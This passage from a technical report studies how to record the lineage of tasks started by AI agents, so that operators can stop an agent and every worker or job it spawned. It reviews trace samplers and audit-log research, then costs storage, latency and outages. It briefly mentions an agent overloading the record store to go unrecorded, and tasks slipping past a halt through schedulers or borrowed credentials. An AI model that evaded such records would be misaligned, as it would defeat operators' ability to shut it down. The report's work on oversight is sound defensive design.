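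When Autoscope drops a span, the span's ID is lost too, so any surviving child spans have no recorded parent until the tool infers one. That inference may well be right for a program with fixed steps, but an AI agent's model decides at run time how many subagents to start. The code may have only one line that starts a subagent, and that line doesn't show whether the agent used it four times or 40. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that code analysis has trouble with network calls, programs that choose functions by name at run time, and work on several threads. They fill some of these gaps by generating test traffic and observing which calls occur, but test traffic can't show what a particular agent will decide in a later run.

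Even a correct inference restores only part of the information an operator needs for a shutdown, because it names the function but not the process or container that ran it. Autoscope also estimates missing durations from past averages. An operator who mistook these estimates for measurements might conclude that a worker had ended when it was still running.

### Gleaner: one trace of each kind

*Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) returns to dropping whole traces but tries to choose better ones to keep. This tail sampler reduces each trace, including the messages that programs log, to a set of event pairs such as "subagent ended, worker started". It then selects traces that differ from one another, favouring those with errors and those from parts of the system that have raised an alarm. Comparing sets is much faster than comparing trees, and Gleaner takes 0.74 milliseconds per trace.

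The researchers tested it on 1.47 million traces from the railway ticket system, collected during 161 deliberate faults. They gave the samples to three tools that look for the cause of a fault. One tool ranked the right cause first in 56% of cases with 1% of the traces, and in 41% with all of them. Another did so in 19% of cases with the sample and 11% with all the traces, and the third did equally well either way.

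Gleaner keeps every span of the traces it selects, so their links remain intact, but it discards the other traces. Its selection method makes this loss worse for lineage. Each set contains a pair only once so that parallel calls don't make similar requests look different. As a result, an agent that starts 500 healthy workers produces the same set as one that starts five. Unless the larger run is also slow or logs errors, Gleaner treats it as a duplicate of the ordinary one and doesn't prioritize keeping it.

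### Audit logs and the questions investigators ask

Investigators of a computer break-in ask questions much like an operator's, such as where a suspicious file came from and what else the attacker's program touched. They can find answers in the operating system's audit log, which records when a process starts another process, reads a file or opens a network connection. Researchers turn these events into a dependence graph, in which processes, files and connections are points and each event is a timestamped link between them.

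Such logs can reach gigabytes per machine per day, and attacks can go unnoticed for months. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, therefore asked which events can be removed from a log without changing the results of any forensic analysis. They start from the fact that an event can affect only later events. If a process downloads data from one site, saves a file and then contacts a second site, the file depends on the first site but not on the second.

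Let Anc(v, t) be everything that an item v depends on at time t. A shortened log preserves full dependence if it meets two conditions:

- A backward search from any v at any time t finds the same Anc(v, t) as in the original log.
- A forward search from any item u reaches the same items as before, provided that it starts at a moment when Anc(u, t) has just grown.

The second condition ignores the moments in between because a program can become compromised only by taking in something new.

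To shorten the log, the method checks each event as it arrives. If an event would add a link from u to v, and v already has a link from the current version of u, the method discards the event. Otherwise it stores the link. If something else has already received data from v, it also starts a new version of v, so that the earlier recipient doesn't appear to depend on the later input. A process that alternates between reading one file and writing another, 1,000 times each, produces 2,000 events, but the shortened log needs only two. Hossain and colleagues prove that the method preserves full dependence. They also prove that, with a more thorough check that searches all of v's ancestors, no log with fewer links or versions could preserve full dependence.

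They tested it on logs from two desktop computers used in a staged attack exercise and from three servers in their own laboratory. On average, the method left one event in 7. A looser variant, which preserves only dependence on original sources such as network connections, left one in 9.2. An earlier technique left one in 1.8. Combined with a more compact file format, the two variants made the logs about 35 and 41 times smaller on disk. For five staged attacks, searches of the shortened logs found exactly the same items as searches of the full ones.

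Hossain and colleagues shorten only the records of reading, writing and loading. Their most useful decision for lineage was to keep every record of one process starting another or replacing its program. These records made up only 0.5–1.7% of events. On the busier desktop, that was about 360,000 of 72.6 million events in two weeks.

The guarantee covers what the original log contained, and an operating system's log is an imperfect record of an agent's tasks. If one process runs an orchestrating agent and all four subagents, the log shows a single process. If a worker schedules a job, the log records the scheduler as the job's parent. The graph can still connect the job to the worker if the worker wrote a file that the scheduler later read. But a forward search from the worker will also return every other job the scheduler starts after reading that file, because anything a process has read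 counts as a possible influence on everything it does next.

### A dispute over what a shortened log loses

An independent test by Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, raised doubts about shortened logs, including those of Hossain and colleagues. They ran several published methods on six attack scenarios and counted how many relevant events remained. Some methods removed up to 93.7% of a log, and in the worst case only 7.3% of the evidence about the attacker was left.

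Hossain and colleagues guarantee that a search finds the same items, while Michael and colleagues count the events that remain. If a file depends on a website through two routes, a method can delete one route and still correctly identify the file's origin, but an investigator loses an event that might have explained how the attack worked. An operator who wants to find out which tasks descend from an agent mainly needs the guarantee that Hossain and colleagues provide.

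Michael and colleagues' own method, LogApprox, learns each program's ordinary file activity and drops the events that match. File activity made up 89% of the events in their data. LogApprox keeps all links between processes, and between processes and the network, so both teams left process starts untouched despite their different standards.

Later work has moved towards lossless compression. *LESS* (2024) distinguishes it from reduction methods that discard part of the graph, and warns that discarding data can make what remains invalid. *SEAL* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that searches of its compressed logs return exactly the same results as searches of the originals, and that 89% of the searches run faster. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025) trains a neural network to reproduce the graph and stores a table of corrections for the network's mistakes. Its tests covered seven sets of logs with more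 than a billion entries in total.

### Diagnostic value and ancestry

The table shows what each method leaves of a healthy request, the kind that a sampler is most likely to discard.

| Method | What remains | Whether every parent-child link survives |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | everything, for about a minute | only if a trigger fires in time |
| Mint, traces not selected | an outline without span IDs | no |
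| Mint, compression alone | everything | yes |
| Autoscope | some spans | only where the code determines the rest |
| Gleaner | usually nothing | no |
| Hossain and colleagues | all process starts, fewer reads and writes | yes, between processes |
| SEAL and DEHYDRATOR | everything in the log | yes, between processes |

The tracing researchers judged their systems by how well they helped engineers find faults. Only Zhang and colleagues measured whether traces arrived complete, and only for requests that had set off a trigger. For finding faults, a second trace or span that looks like the first adds little, so Mint, Autoscope and Gleaner all save space by letting one example represent many. But an operator who has to stop 20 identical workers needs a record of each one.

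The security researchers also drop duplicates, but they only count an event as a duplicate if it adds nothing to a process's ancestry. The log can omit a second read of an unchanged file because it gives the process no new ancestor. It must keep a second process start, even one that closely resembles the first, because each start creates another process. Under the same test, a team could sample most of the spans for model calls and tool use in an agent's trace, but would have to keep every span that starts a task.

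## What a complete lineage record costs

Keeping every span that starts a task, or having a launcher write two small records per task, takes far less storage than full tracing. Unlike a sampled trace store, though, a launcher makes every task wait for a write before it starts, and no task can start if the record store fails.

### Storage for the example service

We assume that each of the example service's 26 million daily tasks produces 40 debugging spans of 1 KB each, plus a start record and an end record of 200 bytes each.

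| Data | Calculation | Per day | Over 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spans | 26 million × 40 × 1 KB | 1.04 TB | 416 TB |
| Spans at 1% sampling | 1% of the above | 10.4 GB | 4.2 TB |
| Lineage records | 26 million × 2 × 200 bytes | 10.4 GB | 4.2 TB |

A 400-day retention period leaves a full year for audits after the day-20 job ends. The team could store the complete tree of every request in the space that a 1% sample takes up.

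The 200-byte estimate is fairly safe because a lineage record consists mostly of IDs and times. Worker 12's start record is about 190 bytes when written as labelled text, and its end record is shorter.

The figures for spans are less certain. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of faults in agent systems, reports tens to a few hundred spans per run, with 64 in one example. If the 26 tasks in the example tree produced 300 spans in total, they would average about 12 each.

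Span sizes vary too. In a test published by CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Jaeger, the ClickHouse database compressed 10 million spans 8.6-fold. daily.dev, a news site for developers, gives the sizes as about 6 GiB before compression and 722 MiB after, or roughly 640 bytes per uncompressed span. Sousa, a Dynatrace customer, quotes Dynatrace's typical span size as 1.5 to 2 KiB but reports seeing smaller spans.

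Lineage records compress less well. Coroot, another monitoring company, published column sizes for 410 million stored spans. Operation names shrank more than 800-fold because they repeat so often, but parent IDs and timestamps shrank only about twofold.

| Assumptions | All spans per day | Lineage records per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 spans per task, 2 KB each | 2.1 TB | 10.4 GB | 200 |
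| 40 spans per task, 1 KB each | 1.04 TB | 10.4 GB | 100 |
| 40 spans per task, 640 bytes each | 666 GB | 10.4 GB | 64 |
| 40 spans per task, 1 KB each, all data compressed | 121 GB | 5.2 GB | 23 |
| 300 spans per request, 640 bytes each | 192 GB | 10.4 GB | 18 |

The original ratio of 100 is therefore uncertain by a factor of about five, mostly towards smaller savings.

Lineage is a smaller share of the stored data in long agent runs. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured everything that agents leave on disk, including logs and saved states. In one production system, the median task left 715 KB, close to the 1 MB of spans that the example assumes per request. But one task in ten left more than about 81 MB, and the system averaged about 56 MB per recorded round. In a controlled test, an agent that reread the same 2 KB file 200 times left 323 MB, because its framework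 saved the full history at every step. Its lineage would still be one start record and one end record, however long it ran.

### What providers charge

In September 2026, Datadog charged $0.10 per GB to receive trace data and $1.70 per million spans to index them, which makes them searchable for 15 days. For the example's 31.2 billion spans a month, that is $3,120 to receive them and $53,040 to index them. Datadog's March 2026 price for 30 days of indexing was $2.50 per million spans, which would come to $78,000. Google Cloud charged $0.20 per million spans in April 2026.

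The example's traces, at about 1 MB each, would exceed the size cap of AWS X-Ray, which otherwise looks like the cheapest option. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch* lists $0.000005 per X-Ray trace (June 2026), or $150 a month for the example's 30 million traces.

Lineage records can go into ordinary log or file storage instead. The table gives the monthly cost once the store has filled up. It uses log prices from Datadog's *Pricing* (November 2026), Google Cloud (August 2026) and the CloudWatch page, and the storage rate from an example in AWS's *Amazon S3* (October 2026).

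| Data kept | Service | Rate | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spans, 15 days | Datadog traces | $0.10 per GB received, $1.70 per million indexed | $56,160 |
| 1% of spans, 15 days | Datadog traces | the same | $562 |
| All spans, 30 days | Google Cloud Trace | $0.20 per million | $6,240 |
| All spans, 400 days | Amazon S3 | $0.0265 per GB per month | $11,000 |
| Lineage, 400 days | Datadog logs | $0.10 per GB received, $0.05 per million records per month | $1,071 |
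| Lineage, 400 days | AWS CloudWatch logs | $0.50 per GB received, $0.03 per GB per month | $281 |
| Lineage, 400 days | Google Cloud logs | $0.50 per GB with 30 days included, then $0.01 per GB per month | $194 |
| Lineage, 400 days | Amazon S3 | $0.0265 per GB per month | $110 |

These sums leave out free allowances, discounts, searches and Datadog's charge per machine, and they count a gigabyte as a billion bytes.

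The S3 figure also assumes that the team packs many records into each file. AWS charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes, so storing 52 million records a day as separate files would cost $7,800 a month, about 70 times as much as the storage. Some of its cheaper storage classes also bill every small file as if it held 128 KB, enough for about 650 records. The launcher should therefore write to a database first and copy finished records to S3 in bulk. The database can stay small because the example has only about 21.7 million open tasks at any moment (20 million waiting jobs and 1.7 million running workers), and their start records take up 4.3 GB. Records of the three finished ancestors above each waiting job add at most 12 GB.

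Volume alone doesn't rule out keeping every span. The example service produces about 12,000 spans per second. The design company Canva handles nearly 3 million per second with 14-fold compression, according to ClickHouse (2025). But sending spans slows programs down. In a stress test by Zhang and colleagues, on two services that did no other work, tracing every request with Jaeger and a tail sampler cut peak throughput by 41.7%. Hindsight, which leaves the data in local memory unless something triggers its collection, cut it by 0.9%.

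Sampling lowers the bill, and Datadog's *Ingestion Sampling with OpenTelemetry* presents it partly as a way to control costs. But sampling has its own costs, and OpenTelemetry notes that keeping more data may be cheaper.

For expensive agents, price is a weak reason to prefer lineage records to full tracing. Even at Datadog's rates, full tracing costs about a fifth of a cent per request in the example. *Insights Generator* (2026) compared five AI systems that analyse agent traces, and their average model costs ranged from $5.13 to $44.21 per run. A team running agents that expensive could keep every span with little effect on its total bill. But it would still lose the searchable spans after 15 days, and its tasks would still start before the store had confirmed any record of them.

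### Ten milliseconds before each start

Suppose storing a start record safely on more than one machine takes 10 milliseconds. For an agent that runs for ten minutes, this adds 0.0017% to the total time. The systems in *Insights Generator* took 14.6 to 48.4 minutes on average, so the delay would be an even smaller share of their running time. But a service call that normally takes 2 milliseconds would take 12, six times as long.

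The delays add up along a chain. In the example, a worker can start only after the launcher has written records for the orchestrating agent, the subagent and the worker itself, which takes 30 milliseconds.

A large fan-out is slower because each start also updates the parent's child count, so two children of one parent can't start at the same moment. At 10 milliseconds per transaction, a parent can start 100 children per second, and starting 5,000 takes 50 seconds. If the launcher stores 100 start records and the new count together in one transaction, the wait falls to half a second. Writing an end record doesn't delay anything, because the task has already finished.

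### Which starts to record

By this arithmetic, the write adds less than 1% to the running time of any task that lasts longer than a second. But duration is a poor way to decide which task starts to record, because a script that runs for 2 milliseconds can schedule a job for day 20.

A better test is to imagine the operator stopping the caller immediately after the action. If anything the action set in motion would keep running or start later, the launcher has to record it first.

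| Action | Continues after the caller stops? | Start record |
|---|---|---|
| Start an agent or worker in its own container | yes | yes |
| Schedule a job | yes, it runs later | yes |
| Ask another system to run a build or create a machine | yes | yes |
| Start a subagent inside the caller's own process | no | only if the operator may want to stop it separately |
| Run a shell command in the caller's container | no, if stopping the caller stops the container | no |
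| Call a model, read a file or query a database | at most for a moment | no |

Under this test, each task in the example needs one start record and one end record. Most of a task's 40 spans describe steps that end when the task does. Recording all 40 would take 416 GB a day instead of 10.4 GB and add 10 milliseconds to every database query.

The operator loses some evidence when the lineage records leave out the finer steps. The records show which subagent sent files to an unknown address and which five workers it started, but not which tool call sent the files or what the files contained. The team's trace spans may hold that information, if the sampler kept them.

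The records also omit influence between tasks when neither started the other. If subagent 3 writes false figures into a shared file and one of subagent 1's workers reads it, that worker is not a descendant of subagent 3, so it will keep running when the operator stops subagent 3 and its descendants. Finding the worker requires a log of file reads and writes, such as an operating system's audit log.

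Messages are the hardest case. When a worker queues a message and an agent that is already running picks it up, no new task starts, yet the worker's request continues after the worker has stopped. The team can either have the launcher treat each such handover as a start or accept that stopping the worker will not cancel work it has already handed over.

### When the record store is down

If no task can start without a record, any failure of the record store also stops new work. A store that is available 99.9% of the time is down in a 30-day month for:

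30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

In the example service, that would block about 780,000 task starts. Tasks already running would continue, but an orchestrating agent that could not start its subagents might fail. The launcher could hold a request for a job due on day 20 and schedule the job 43 minutes later without harm.

The operator also can't read the list of open tasks when the store is down, so a shutdown during an outage requires a second copy of the list or the machines' own lists of containers.

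Keeping several copies of the store can shorten the outages, depending on how many copies must confirm a record before its task starts. These figures assume that each store is available 99.9% of the time and that the stores fail independently.

| Design | New work blocked per month | What the operator needs for a complete list |
|---|---|---|
| One store | 43 minutes | that store |
| Two stores, both must confirm | 86 minutes | either store |
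| Two stores, either may confirm | 2.6 seconds | both stores |
| Three stores, two must confirm | 7.8 seconds | any two stores |

The design with three stores is the best compromise. Every record reaches at least two of them, so the operator can recover every record by reading any two. Three copies on S3 would cost about $330 a month, and copying the data between regions at AWS's rate of $0.02 per GB adds about $12. The launcher has to wait for the second-fastest store, and that wait may exceed 10 milliseconds if the stores are far apart.

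In practice, the stores will not fail independently. A faulty software update or an expired certificate can take down all three at once, so a team still has to decide what the launcher does when it can't store a record.

The launcher could let low-risk tasks start while the store is down. If it classed 90% of tasks as low-risk, 43 minutes of downtime would block 78,000 starts instead of 780,000, but 702,000 tasks would start without a record. Like a head sampler, the launcher has to decide before the task has done anything, so a task that looked harmless may turn out to be the one an operator has to stop. An agent that wanted to avoid being recorded would also have a reason to overload the store.

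A team can limit the damage by preventing unrecorded tasks from starting others and giving them credentials and containers that expire after ten minutes, so that every unrecorded task has ended within ten minutes of the outage ending. An operator who has to stop an agent during the outage still can't show that the list of tasks is complete, and an auditor would have to treat every request from those 43 minutes as undecided. Accepting these gaps may be better than refusing work if a service's customers are waiting for answers, but an operator who expects shutdown orders should block new tasks during the outage instead.

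### Stopping a whole account instead

An operator could halt everything under the customer's account without using the tree. This takes one action, requires no parent IDs and works even if the operator does not yet know which agent caused the problem. In an emergency, it will often be the right first step.

Halting the account also stops the customer's other work. Suppose the customer sends 10,000 of the service's million daily requests. At any moment, about 833 of those requests have workers running, with 16,700 workers in all, and 200,000 of the customer's jobs are waiting. If the operator halts the account to stop one request with 20 workers and a job, the halt also stops 832 other requests and cancels nearly 200,000 other jobs. If the workers are on average halfway through their two-hour runs, about 16,700 hours of work are lost. At an assumed 10 cents per worker-hour, that is $1,670,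 which is more than the price of storing every customer's lineage in S3 for a year.

Storage is the smallest cost of a launcher, however. Engineers have to build the launcher, move every team's agents onto it and keep its database running, which could easily cost more than an engineer's salary each year. An operator with small customers and one emergency every few years might reasonably choose to halt accounts and compensate customers instead.

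The two approaches also work well together. An operator who can freeze containers instead of destroying them can stop the whole account at once, then use the lineage records to release the tasks unrelated to the problem. Without those records, the operator has to guess which tasks are safe to release.

An account halt can also miss descendants. If the scheduler runs jobs under its own account, halting the customer's account leaves the day-20 job in place. The halt could also miss tasks an agent started with a colleague's credentials, or a machine it created at another cloud company with the customer's key. The launcher lists the scheduled job whatever account it runs under, and it lists the machine if the agent had to request it through the launcher. Neither the account halt nor the launcher's list covers tasks that another company's systems later start.

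The operator must also be able to show that an account halt was complete. That requires start records to list every task started under the account and end records to show that each one has ended. Leaving out the parent ID would save only 8 of the 200 bytes, so proving an account halt requires nearly the same record as proving that one agent was stopped.

### What the records reveal about customers

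After 400 days, the example service holds records of 10.4 billion tasks. Even without prompts or answers, these records can reveal how customers work. If application logs or billing data connect a trace ID to a customer, the lineage records show when the customer's agents ran, how many tasks each request created and which jobs repeat.

Suppose a law firm's requests normally create about 25 tasks each on weekdays. Then, for two weeks, they create 2,400 tasks every night. A month later, one of the firm's clients announces a takeover. Anyone who could read the lineage records during those two weeks could have guessed that something large was coming.

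Extra fields make such guesses easier. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes spans that hold the IDs of the session, agent and model request, the model's name and, optionally, a preview or hash of the prompt. A hash hides the text, but someone who suspects a particular prompt can hash it and compare the two. A task name such as "draft-redundancy-letters" can reveal just as much. The launcher should give tasks random IDs and leave out names, prompt previews and prompt hashes, since a shutdown doesn't need them.

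The field that explains how to stop each task creates a security risk, because its entries together show which machines and containers are in use. The launcher needs these entries only while tasks are open. Once a task tree has ended, the launcher can move the records to an archive with stricter access rules.

The operator can also keep the link between trace IDs and customers in a separate table that few people can read. But it can't delete that link early, because an order to stop one customer's agents identifies them by the customer's name, and an auditor may ask about the same customer a year later.

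Yu and colleagues point out that storing agent data adds to governance and deletion duties as well as storage. For lineage records, those duties matter more than the storage price. Keeping the example's records for another 100 days would add 2.6 billion tasks to the history but only about $28 to the monthly S3 bill. Because the operator has almost no financial reason to delete anything, the operator has to set an end date for the audit period and have the launcher enforce it.
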